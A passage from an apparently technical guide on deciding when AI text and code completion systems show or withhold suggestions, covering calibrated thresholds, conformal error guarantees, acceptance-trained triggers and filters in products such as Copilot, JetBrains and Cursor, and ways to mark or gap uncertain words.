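The simplest correction is to sort past completions into bands by score and use the observed acceptance rate in each band. If users accepted 15% of the completions that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, a new completion in that band has an estimated acceptance probability of 0.15. If the threshold is 0.20, the system should hide that completion, even though its raw score is far higher.

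The extended rule needs two such corrections, one for acceptance and one for errors among accepted completions. The first comes from logs, but the second requires someone to check whether accepted statements were true, which is slow and hardest for obscure topics.

A score can also be well calibrated overall but badly wrong on rare topics. Suppose completions in the top band are right 97% of the time, so their 3% error rate passes the 5% limit in the example above. If 95% of these completions concern well-documented topics and are right 99% of the time, the other 5% are right only about 59% of the time. The global threshold would then let through completions about rare topics, such as villages, with an error rate of 41%. More data with the same mix of topics would still average 97%, so the builder has to measure accuracy on rare topics separately.

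### Choosing the threshold from held-out examples

A builder who mainly wants to limit errors can calibrate the threshold instead of every score. Conformal methods do this with labelled examples held out of training. The score only has to rank right completions above wrong ones reasonably well.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version that controls the error rate among shown answers. Applied to completions, it works like this:

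1. Choose a limit on the error rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance that the procedure will miss it, such as 5%.
2. Have the model complete the held-out prefixes, score each completion and label it right or wrong.
3. Fix a list of possible thresholds before looking at the labels.
4. For each threshold, count the completions that pass and the wrong ones among them, then calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate.
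5. Use the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is no higher than 5%. If there isn't one, show nothing.

Suppose a builder wants an error rate of at most 5%, and 12 of the 400 completions that pass a threshold are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate may be higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact calculation for proportions, gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.8%, so the threshold qualifies. Under the Hoeffding bound, a simpler formula, the limit is 9.1% and the threshold would fail.

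Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method divides the 5% chance of failure among them. With ten candidates, the exact limit for the same counts rises to about 6%, and the threshold no longer qualifies. Testing a short list chosen in advance is therefore better than trying every possible value.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models and two sets of questions, scoring answers by semantic entropy over ten samples. They divided each set into calibration and test halves in 100 random ways. These are results for four of the models on trivia questions, using the exact bound:

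| Model | Errors with no filter | Coverage at a 5% limit | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 of 100 | 51.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 of 100 | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |

At the 5% limit, Llama answered more questions than the larger Qwen model even though it made more errors without a filter, presumably because its scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. The choice of bound also mattered, since the simpler formula never yielded a valid threshold at 5% for six of the seven models on these questions.

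Average test errors stayed within the limit in nearly every case. One exception was Vicuna 13B, an older model, on common-sense questions. Calibration found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error rate in those splits was 5.5%. When a limit is barely achievable, the calibration sets that yield a threshold tend to be those that happen to contain unusually few errors. The experiments also tried every observed score as a threshold without dividing the allowed chance of failure among them, so the proof for a fixed list of thresholds does not strictly cover these results.

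### What the guarantee covers

With the limits above, Dong and Shinnou guarantee that in at least 95% of possible calibration sets, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one whose long-run error rate among shown completions is at most 5%. This guarantee depends on new prefixes coming from the same population as the held-out ones, and on the model and the way it generates text staying the same. It doesn't cover the correctness of any particular completion, or the error rate for each topic, each user or the next hundred completions.

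What counts as "wrong" also depends on how the answers were labeled. On the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. A rule like that might accept a sentence with the wrong surname, in which case the guarantee would cover similarity to the reference rather than factual accuracy.

Other conformal methods guarantee less, although their descriptions can sound similar. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a suggestion system receives 1,000 prefixes and shows 200 completions, 50 of them wrong, it meets a 5% limit, but a quarter of the completions users see are wrong. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that its bound is an average over calibration sets, so the error rate at the threshold a builder gets from one set may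 exceed the limit.

A system can also satisfy an error limit by showing almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied guarantees that combine an error limit with a minimum coverage, for systems whose incoming questions differ from the labelled ones. Guaranteeing both is much harder. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the version that had to estimate how the questions had changed could certify both in only eight, and both guarantees held in all eight. When the system was calibrated on SQuAD questions and tested for certification on NewsQA, a different question set, the method issued no guarantee.

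### When the topics or users change

News events, new users and new features change the mix of prefixes. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows how much this can weaken a limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions. If a tenth of the prefixes move to new topics, a system set to a 5% limit could show wrong completions for up to 15% of prefixes, because every completion on the new topics might be shown and wrong.

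The order of prefixes matters as well. A person may spend an hour writing about one village, which puts many difficult prefixes together. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on medical and mathematics questions arranged in unfavourable orders, such as easy ones before hard ones. In one arrangement of the mathematics questions, a standard conformal method exceeded its 5% error limit in all ten runs, with an error rate of 14.6%. A method designed to stay within its limit throughout the sequence did so in all 16 settings tested.

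Changing the prompt can also invalidate a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for a 10% error limit using an ordinary prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. With the old threshold, the error rate was 20.3%. Recalibrating on the new prompt reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Builders should therefore recalibrate after changing the model, the prompt or the retrieval system.

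Some scores stay more reliable than others when the topic changes. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, used a conformal threshold to stop models from reasoning at length about unanswerable questions. They calibrated it on one set of school mathematics problems and tested it on four others. Averaged over 12 models, the threshold wrongly stopped 1.3% to 19.4% of answerable questions when it used an entropy score, and 2.6% to 5.5% when it used a count of phrases such as "impossible to determine".

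Xie and colleagues calibrated only on answerable questions and limited how often the model stopped needlessly. Their method counts phrases in long reasoning text, which an inline completion lacks, but a suggestion system could similarly calibrate on a set of good completions to limit how many of them it withholds. The builder wouldn't have to anticipate every kind of bad completion, though the threshold would no longer limit how many bad completions are shown.

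### Separate thresholds for rare topics

Salem and colleagues also tested what happens when hard questions become more common. They used science exam questions and a 10% error limit. The calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3 4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded it in any of 500 trials.

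The original difficulty levels came from the same score the system used to decide when to abstain, which could have exaggerated the problem. When another model's score defined difficulty instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds. These groups are based on difficulty, not topic rarity, but rare topics are likely to cause a similar problem if the model gets them wrong more often at the same score.

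A builder could group prefixes by how often the names in them appear in the training text, but finding enough labelled examples is difficult. Even if the model makes no mistakes, it takes 29 examples to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, 59 for a 5% limit, and 299 for a 1% limit. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions with a 10% limit, it could answer none of them with 25 labelled examples from the new set, 27.7% with 50, and 70.4% with 500.

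No builder will have 59 checked completions about one village. Builders could calibrate the threshold by pooling villages with similar counts, but the guarantee would then hold only on average across the group.

Salem and colleagues' full method arranges groups in a hierarchy and calibrates each one strictly enough for all the limits to hold at once. If a group has no valid threshold, or a completion fails the group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of a broader group. On questions like those in the calibration set, the method cut Qwen's error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, but its coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%, a large loss given that the limit was 10%.

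When a group has too few examples to set its own threshold, falling back to a broader group's threshold is risky for weakly supported topics. The broader group consists mostly of other topics, so its threshold again mostly reflects them. A suggestion system should show no completion in that case, because the user usually spends only a few more seconds typing without one.

### Fixing coverage first

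Xu and colleagues, who developed the geometry-based confidence score, choose a threshold to reach a target coverage, the share of questions answered, instead of an error limit. To answer half of all questions, their conformal abstention method sets the threshold at the median uncertainty of the calibration answers. With n calibration examples and no tied scores, expected coverage is at least the target and less than 1/(n + 1) above it. Setting the threshold this way needs no labels, so a builder could use it to set a display rate like Smart Compose's.

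The labels then give a lower bound on the share of shown answers that are right:

[(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))] × c/n

Here 1 − α is the target coverage, c is the number of right answers in the calibration set, and 1 − β is the share of right answers guaranteed to pass. If 60% of answers are right, the target coverage is 50%, and at least 80% of right answers pass, the bound is about (0.80 / 0.50) × 0.60, or 96%.

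The bound uses c/n, the accuracy on the calibration set, in place of the model's true accuracy. If 60 out of 100 calibration answers are right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The bound is therefore only an estimate when the calibration set is small, as it would be for a rare topic.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on six sets of questions covering facts, science, mathematics and common sense. They varied coverage from 10% to 90% and split the questions into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. Their own score, which measures how the model's feed-forward layers change its internal representation of the text, did best. On average, 75.0% of the answers that passed its threshold were correct.

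A quarter of the displayed answers were therefore wrong, five times the break-even error probability in the earlier example. A system can meet the guarantee and still be wrong too often to be used for factual completions. The score also had an advantage over the other methods in the main comparison, because Xu and colleagues trained it on labelled questions from the same sets. Its accuracy on topics without labelled questions is unknown.

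### Showing a completion now or waiting

All these rules apply to one completion at a time, but the system can make a new suggestion after every letter a person types. Chitnis and colleagues studied when a system should withhold a worthwhile suggestion in order to make a better one later.

Suppose the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". A rule that doesn't consider waiting shows one of them if the expected saving is positive. Waiting for one more letter would reveal which word to suggest, but the user would have to type a letter that a correct guess would have saved.

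Let L be the number of letters still missing, r the time to read one letter and g the time to move the eyes, both measured in units of the time it takes to type a letter. The short-sighted rule shows a word when:

L(0.5 − r) − g > 0

Waiting is better when:

(L + 1)r + g > 1

With L at 2 and assuming eye movement takes no time, both conditions hold when r is between 1/3 and 1/2. Looking ahead therefore beats showing the word immediately only when reading a letter takes at least a third as long as typing one. Chitnis and colleagues initially estimated a far lower ratio, with 40 milliseconds to read a letter and 521 to write one by hand. Even with a reading time chosen to make looking ahead more useful, the two approaches differed in only about 2% of situations in a test with 500 words.

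The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to train several systems to decide when to show a word to a simulated user. The best system earned an average reward of 9.37 per sentence, compared with 9.27 for a fixed threshold of 0.3, a difference within the margin of error.

In a user study, nine people typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions, which gave 3,968 matching keystrokes to compare. Suggestions delayed the next keystroke by about 10 milliseconds when they matched what the person was typing and by about 50 milliseconds when they didn't. Longer suggestions did not cause longer delays, and people did not become less likely to accept suggestions as they saw more of them.

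When Chitnis and colleagues added these delays to the simulation, the best threshold was zero, so the system would always show its top suggestion. They don't recommend this, because earlier research found that people dislike constant suggestions even when speed alone would favour them. The participants were also copying supplied sentences, so they could spot a mismatch at once and never had to judge whether a statement was true.

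Even if a factual completion takes no attention to ignore, the user may accept one that is wrong. If a completion saves one second and an accepted error wastes 60, the system should show the completion only when the probability of error is below 1/60, or about 1.7%.

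## Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

A suggestion system's logs record which completions users accepted, so a builder can train a small model to predict whether a user will accept the next one without labeling any data by hand. This prediction supplies the acceptance probability in the break-even rule. Each training example pairs a situation, such as the text before the cursor and the user's response to earlier suggestions, with a label, usually "accepted" or "not accepted". A trigger can use only the situation to make its prediction, while a filter can also use the drafted completion.

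### Early triggers and filters

Google's Smart Reply offered three short answers to an incoming email. *Smart Reply* (2016) describes a trigger that ran on every message before the slower language model. The trigger was a small neural network that read the words of the message and facts about the sender, such as whether the recipient had replied to them before. It was trained to predict whether the recipient had answered the message from a phone, not whether anyone had used a suggestion. It had an AUROC of 0.854 and let through about 11% of messages. For example, it should stop a newsletter that asks "Where do you want to go today?", since a model can easily write replies to it but nobody wants to send one. Google observed that triggering slightly too often might be worthwhile, because an unused suggestion barely inconvenienced the user.

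*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a similar arrangement for search suggestions in Google's phone keyboard. One model proposed a query, and a second model, trained on users' clicks, determined whether the keyboard showed it. Google called the second model a triggering model, although it was a filter, like Smart Compose's threshold check.

*copilot internals*, Thakkar's 2022 analysis of the GitHub Copilot extension, describes a "contextual filter score". Despite its name, the score was a trigger, because the extension computed it before contacting the language model. The extension used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. The 11 inputs included the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion, the time since that response, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, the extension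 did not request a suggestion.

The last character of the prompt could change the score a lot. A closing parenthesis had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one had a weight of 0.932, a difference that multiplies the odds by about seven. A prompt that scored 10% with a closing parenthesis would score about 43% with an opening one, which makes sense because an open parenthesis leaves something to finish. GitHub did not publish what the score was trained to predict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it was whether the user would accept the suggestion.

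### Deciding before and after drafting

Mozannar and colleagues trained both a trigger and a filter on Copilot logs from 535 Microsoft programmers, who wrote Python over a two-week period. The programmers saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. Continuing to type counted as a rejection. The two models work in sequence:

1. When the programmer pauses, the first model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the recent session.
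2. If that estimate is decisive enough, the system acts on it and can withhold a suggestion without generating one.
3. Otherwise Copilot drafts a suggestion, and the second model, which also reads the draft, determines whether to show it.

A model predicts acceptance much better when it can read the draft. The first model, which couldn't, had an AUROC of 0.63, while the second had 0.78, or 0.795 when it could also learn each programmer's habits.

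The researchers then replayed logged suggestions to see which ones the system would have hidden. A cautious setting hid 25.3% of them, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions. A stricter setting, which did not try to limit how many drafts were generated, hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

These percentages make the loss of accepted suggestions look smaller than it is, because even if the filter had hidden suggestions at random, 77.5% of them would have been ones programmers rejected. Programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data. The cautious setting would have hidden about 13 of those 225, or 6%, and the stricter one about 46, or 20%.

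Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the stricter setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, and they expect this to be an overestimate. Part of the overestimate comes from an error in their formula, which subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6% of all suggestions. For every 1,000 suggestions, the stricter setting would have shown 471 and hidden 46 of the 225 that were accepted. That leaves 179 accepted out of 471, or 38%. The same correction reduces the cautious setting's gain from 7.2 to 5.8 percentage points.

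A replay also can't show how programmers would have behaved if the suggestions had been withheld. Some rejected suggestions may have been useful, for instance by giving a programmer an idea. GitHub put a minimal version of the method into a later release of Copilot.

### JetBrains' trigger and filter

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has tested this kind of system on its users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of the company's drafts reached the screen and that users accepted 31% of those, or about one in ten of all drafts.

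The trigger uses 120 inputs, such as typing speed, that are available before the language model runs. The filter uses a few hundred more, which describe the context sent to the model, the model's run and the completion. An accepted completion counts as a positive example, and an ignored or rejected one as a negative. The trigger and filter each consist of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both are fast enough to run on almost every keystroke.

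De Moor and colleagues ran offline tests on between 61,000 and 178,000 logged completions for each of four programming languages. They allowed the trigger and filter together to block 10% of the completions that users had accepted, then varied how much of the blocking the trigger did. Leaving more of the blocking to the filter worked better for Kotlin, but the trigger was sometimes the better choice for PHP, even though the filter has more information. The researchers suspect that the filter had too little training data.

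JetBrains also tried a larger model that read the code around the cursor, using 28,000 completions from 98 people inside the company. At some settings it blocked more drafts than the decision trees while losing less completed code, but it improved the acceptance rate less. It would also have run too slowly on some users' computers, and it might have memorised private code. The company therefore used the decision trees in its live experiments, which compared users who had a given model with users who didn't.

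The table shows the relative change in each measure. A cancellation means the user pressed escape, clicked elsewhere or moved the cursor. The share of code completed is the number of characters inserted by completions divided by the total number written. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
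| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancellation rate | −36.7% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −35.0% (n.s.) | −4.5% |
| Share of code completed | −9.6% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) | −2.4% |
| Drafts generated | not reported | not reported | not reported | −13.8% |

The filters raised acceptance substantially. With the Java filter, for example, an acceptance rate of 30% would become about 44%. Part of the increase came from a few fixed rules that ran alongside the learned filters, such as one that dropped code that would not compile.

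The filters probably also reduced the amount of code that people completed. It fell in all three comparisons, and although none of the declines is significant on its own, groups of 62 to 151 people are too small to rule out a loss of 10%. De Moor and colleagues treat the decline as a real drawback, and it matches their offline results. If the amount of completed code fell in proportion to the number of acceptances, Java users saw roughly 38% fewer completions, and much of the rise in acceptance rate would come from that reduction.

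The trigger blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of drafts per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues write that the trigger "did not significantly reduce" the number of drafts, though their table doesn't mark the 13.8% as non-significant. The two figures imply about 8% more requests than before. De Moor and colleagues explain that people change how they use completions when the system changes, which creates more occasions for a completion. An offline test can't detect this change in behavior because the logged users never experienced the new trigger.

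### Predicting acceptance from behaviour alone

A trigger can work without using any of the user's text. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes one built for a research centre's code editor plugin. Its inputs include typing speed, pauses, undo use, the number of open files, error counts and recent responses to suggestions. The strongest predictor was the share of recent suggestions the developer had accepted. Fast, steady typing made acceptance less likely, presumably because the developer already knew what to write.

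The trigger's AUROC on held-out examples was 0.726. The researchers chose a low threshold of 0.10, which blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and only 3.5% of those they had accepted. After they switched the trigger on, it blocked 35.1% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

Blocking requests can't explain all of that increase. At the earlier rate, the 2,190 requests in the second period would have led to about 403 acceptances. Even if the trigger had blocked none of those, the acceptance rate among the 1,422 remaining suggestions would have been 28%. Developers accepted 486 of them. Fewer interruptions may have made developers more receptive, or they may have become used to the plugin. Only nine people used it regularly, and the study compared two periods instead of assigning people at random.

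Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, had much more data, with 66,329 interactions from a large technology company. Developers rejected about 90% of the suggestions in the test set, so always predicting rejection would have been about 90% accurate, compared with 97.3% for their filter. The filter found 86% of the accepted suggestions, and 86% of its predicted acceptances were correct.

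The two most useful inputs were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance ratio. Removing the version lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and removing the ratio lowered it by 6.5. The company confirmed that newer editor versions tended to come with newer language models, so the version is probably a proxy for the model.

None of the filter's 12 inputs describes the content of the suggestion. The filter would give "The mayor is Anna Weber" and "The mayor is Karl Huber" the same score if the same person could receive either one at the same moment. It can therefore predict acceptance very well without having any information about which name is right.

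### Cursor's rewards for showing and withholding

The code editor Cursor builds the decision into the model that writes the suggestions. Its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company trains it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

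0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion beats showing nothing only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%. This threshold applies when an acceptance helps three times as much as a rejection hurts. To get a different threshold t, a builder would set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

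The model never has to output p. It chooses its actions partly at random, and training makes rewarded actions more likely, following the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s, R is the reward, J is the average reward, and E is the average over the model's own actions. An action is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. In this basic form, showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it has no direct effect on training. The model learns to withhold suggestions because each rejection makes that suggestion less likely, which leaves more probability for the alternatives, including showing nothing.

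The formula requires responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor can't keep reusing old logs. It releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the suggestions removed would have been rejected. That would be a better result than JetBrains' filters appear to have achieved. But these are the company's own figures, and it doesn't report how much code people kept or how often accepted suggestions were wrong.

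GitHub reports similar figures for the November 2025 version of its model for suggesting edits. In live tests, the model showed suggestions 24.5% less often and users accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate, which implies slightly fewer acceptances overall. To make the model suggest edits less readily, GitHub had added training examples in which the right response was no edit.

GitHub's newer work relies less on users' clicks as a reward. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model trained on the grades another language model gives each proposed edit. The developers found that models did better with users when the selection of training examples tolerated abstention in ambiguous cases. They also stopped the editor from bringing back suggestions that the user had already ignored, which reduced dismissals per user by 22.4% without any change to the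 model.

Users' responses still help to test new versions. GitHub's developers assembled equal numbers of logged situations in which users had accepted a suggestion, rejected one, or received none. They measure how often a new model withholds suggestions in each group. A model that withholds 40% of the previously rejected suggestions and 10% of the previously accepted ones has a ratio of 4, and a higher ratio is better. This is an easy way to detect a model that makes fewer suggestions without having become more selective.

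### What a high acceptance rate rewards

GitHub aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with the original Copilot. According to its article *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A programmer is more likely to accept one obvious line than seven lines that all have to be right.

Mozannar and colleagues used 164 programming exercises to demonstrate the problem. They cut the correct solution to each exercise at every possible point and used an acceptance model to pick the piece most likely to be accepted. Once the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the chosen piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 exercises and was a single token for at least 40.

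GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Thakkar found that Copilot checked at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes whether accepted code was still there, allowing for small edits. This measure discourages suggestions that people accept and then delete. But rewards for useful code can also make completions too long. GitHub found that an early version of its reinforcement learning padded them with comments.

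Amazon found a similar gap between acceptance and sales in product search. *Ghosting* (Ramachandran and Murthy, 2019) compared two rules for completing a query inside the search box. One suggested popular queries, and the other suggested a query only if it resembled the shopper's previous search. The popularity rule raised acceptance more, by 9.01% compared with 6.18%, but had no significant effect on sales. The rule based on the previous search raised sales by 0.14%, a gain Amazon would have missed if it had chosen by acceptance rate alone.

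### Suggestions nobody sees

A hidden suggestion produces no label, because users can't accept or reject it. Suppose users of a mail program reject most completions about villages, and the filter learns to hide them. The builder then connects the program to municipal websites, and the completions become much better. The filter still hides them, so the logs contain no responses to the improved completions, and retraining on those logs won't correct the filter.

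JetBrains deals with this by switching off its existing models while it collects data for new ones. This makes the product noticeably worse for the users involved, especially when the filter is off, so the company has much less data for training filters than for training triggers.

The system can show users a small random sample of the completions that fall below the threshold, rather than all of them. Suppose 10,000 completions fall below it and the system shows 200 at random. If users accept 30, the acceptance rate among all 10,000 is about 15%, with a margin of error of five percentage points. If the threshold is a 25% acceptance rate, hiding these completions is correct on average. When the builder trains the next filter, each of the 200 examples should count 50 times, because it represents 50 completions.

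Random sampling works poorly for rare topics. If only 100 of the 10,000 completions concern villages, the random sample will contain about two of them. The builder could sample villages more heavily, but then the system would deliberately show people more completions that are likely to be false. Cursor's method also includes randomness, but it has the same problem. Once the model almost never makes a certain kind of suggestion, the system collects almost no evidence that could lead it to make more of them.

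Even more information is lost when a trigger withholds a suggestion, because there is no draft to examine later. Users can supply some of that information by asking for a completion. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) uses data from Code4Me, a plugin that offers completions after certain characters but also lets users request one anywhere. Each manual request marks a moment when a user wanted a suggestion and hadn't received one.

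The system can also draft a completion without showing it and compare the draft with what the user goes on to write. Thakkar found that Copilot recorded the code around the cursor 30 seconds after a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, unless the user had opted out. With the user's consent, a system could record text in the same way after withholding a completion. This method uses computing power on drafts nobody sees, and it undercounts good completions because people often accept wording they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

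For facts, though, a silent comparison has an important advantage over an acceptance label, because the suggestion can't have influenced what the person wrote. Someone who would have accepted "Anna Weber" as the mayor's name may, without a suggestion, look the name up and type "Karl Huber".

### Accepted but false

Acceptance is good evidence that a completion came at a convenient time and looked right, but weaker evidence that it was correct, particularly if the user doesn't know the subject.

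In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully 55 students in an introductory programming course checked suggestions. Their completion tool occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter instead of increasing it. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Students who took longer to respond accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones, but that correlation was only −0.26.

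Some of the 0.73 is arithmetic, because a student who accepts everything will accept the errors too. It is still a problem for a system that learns from acceptances, because the people who accept most readily supply the most positive labels, and their labels are the weakest evidence that a suggestion was correct. The students all worked on the same exercise, so the study can't show whether people accept more errors on topics they know less about, as a stranger to the village probably would.

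Suppose a mail program used Cursor's rewards, 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, and suggested the wrong name for a village's mayor to 100 writers. The 20 who live in the village reject it, but 48 of the other 80 accept it. The total reward is 48 × 0.75 − 52 × 0.25 = +23, so training would make the false completion more likely.

The builder could lower the reward when somebody discovers an error, but most errors go unreported. If the builder learns of only five of the 48, each of those five would need a reward of about −4 instead of 0.75 to cancel out the rest. Measuring how much text people keep wouldn't help much either. Programmers often delete code that fails, but a wrong name in a sent email stays and counts as a success.

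The builder therefore still needs people to check a sample of accepted statements, as the extended break-even rule requires. The builder should also keep the acceptance score separate from any factual check and require a completion to pass both. If the system added the two scores, it could show a completion that nearly everyone accepts even after a lookup had contradicted it.

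## What to show when support is weak

A completion that fails a confidence check or a factual check may still be mostly right. Suppose someone writing about a village types "Please send the invitation to", and the model drafts "the mayor, Anna Weber, at the town hall". The wording is fine, but the mayor is Karl Huber. The system can hide the whole draft, remove or replace the name, warn the user that it may be wrong, or look it up before showing the draft.

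| Option | What the user sees | Cost to the user | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | No completion | Typing the whole phrase | Most of the draft is doubtful, or an error would be serious |
| Stop early | "the mayor" | Typing the rest, including words the model had right | The doubtful word comes near the end |
| Leave a gap | "the mayor, ____, at the town hall" | Filling the gap | The user probably knows the missing word |
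| Use neutral wording | "the mayor's office" | Less specific text | The general version does the job |
| Mark the doubtful part | The full draft with the name underlined | Checking the name | Marks are rare and the user can check |
| Hedge in words | The full draft beside a note such as "I'm not sure of the name" | Reading the note and checking | The screen has room, as in a chat window |
| Look it up | "the mayor, Karl Huber, at the town hall" | Waiting | A reliable page exists |

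The best choice depends partly on what the user knows. A resident can fill the gap with "Karl Huber" in a second or two, while a stranger has to look up the name. A mark helps the stranger only if it prompts them to do so.

Warnings also need to stay visible after the user accepts a suggestion. If the underline disappears when the user presses Tab, nobody rereading the email will see that the name was doubtful. The recipient will take a hedge in the inserted text, such as "the mayor, probably Anna Weber", for the writer's own doubt. A safer design keeps the warning out of the text and displays it until the user confirms or changes the name.

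Showing no suggestions requires the most typing, but it can be better than showing a list that lacks the right answer. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to pick out terms in medical notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 concepts. Some clinicians saw ten suggested labels per term. For one group, the researchers removed the right label from the list in a quarter of the harder cases. On those terms, this group picked out and correctly labelled an average of 53%, compared with 76% both for clinicians with the full list and for those with no list. Some chose a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. The groups had only five to seven members, but the result is a reason not to offer five plausible surnames when the right one may be missing.

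### Stopping early or leaving a gap

Stopping before a doubtful word is easy to build, because the model already produces a probability for each token. But the user also loses everything after that word, such as "at the town hall", whereas leaving a gap in place of the word keeps the rest of the suggestion.

Nearly correct drafts seem to be common, at least in code. Zhu and colleagues analysed 3 million interactions with a code completion tool and found that in 61% of cases, programmers either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected one that was more than 80% similar to what they then wrote. Their rule for when to leave a gap compares the effort of filling it with the effort of correcting a mistake.

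Choosing where to put the gaps is harder. The researchers first tried replacing every token below a fixed probability, or above a fixed entropy, with a gap. They tested a range of cutoffs on several models and found no net benefit, because badly placed gaps cancelled out the gains from good ones. They then trained models on 15,000 examples from user logs. In 10,000 of these, a gap replaced each part of the draft that the user had changed. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, with rewards based on estimated editing effort.

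The researchers tested the result on 523 completions for which human annotators had judged a gap necessary. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters left a gap in 68% of them, and 47% of those completions matched the annotated version exactly. The estimated share of text that users would have to change fell from 60.8% to 36.4%. Training the same model on users' final code, without any gaps, had already reduced it to 39.3%, so most of the improvement in this test came from learning what users write rather than from leaving gaps.

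The results with real users look stronger. In a live comparison covering 1.8 million interactions, cursor movements and edits per completion fell from 4.89 to 3.06 with the gap-leaving model, and time spent reading and editing from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds. The completions were also slightly longer, so the savings didn't come from showing users less text. But if only the gap-leaving model was trained on users' edits, that training could account for part of the gain.

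Gaps suit code editors particularly well because the programmer can press Tab to move to the next one, and an unfilled gap will usually stop the program from running. An email can still be sent with a gap in it, so a mail program would need to warn the writer first.

### How R-U-SURE decides what to mark

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, describe a system that decides which parts of a code suggestion to mark as uncertain by comparing many programs the model might have written:

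1. The model writes several versions of the code, 31 in the main test.
2. The system takes the most likely version as the draft to show, and treats all of the versions as programs the user might want.
3. It looks for the set of marks that would make the draft most useful on average across those possible programs.

Usefulness depends on how much editing the draft would need. In an example with simplified weights, a correct token is worth 1 if unmarked and 0.7 if marked, because the user spends time checking it. A wrong token that the user has to delete costs 1 if unmarked but only 0.3 if marked, because the user is already looking at it. If a share q of the sampled programs contain the token, its average value is:

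unmarked: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

marked: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

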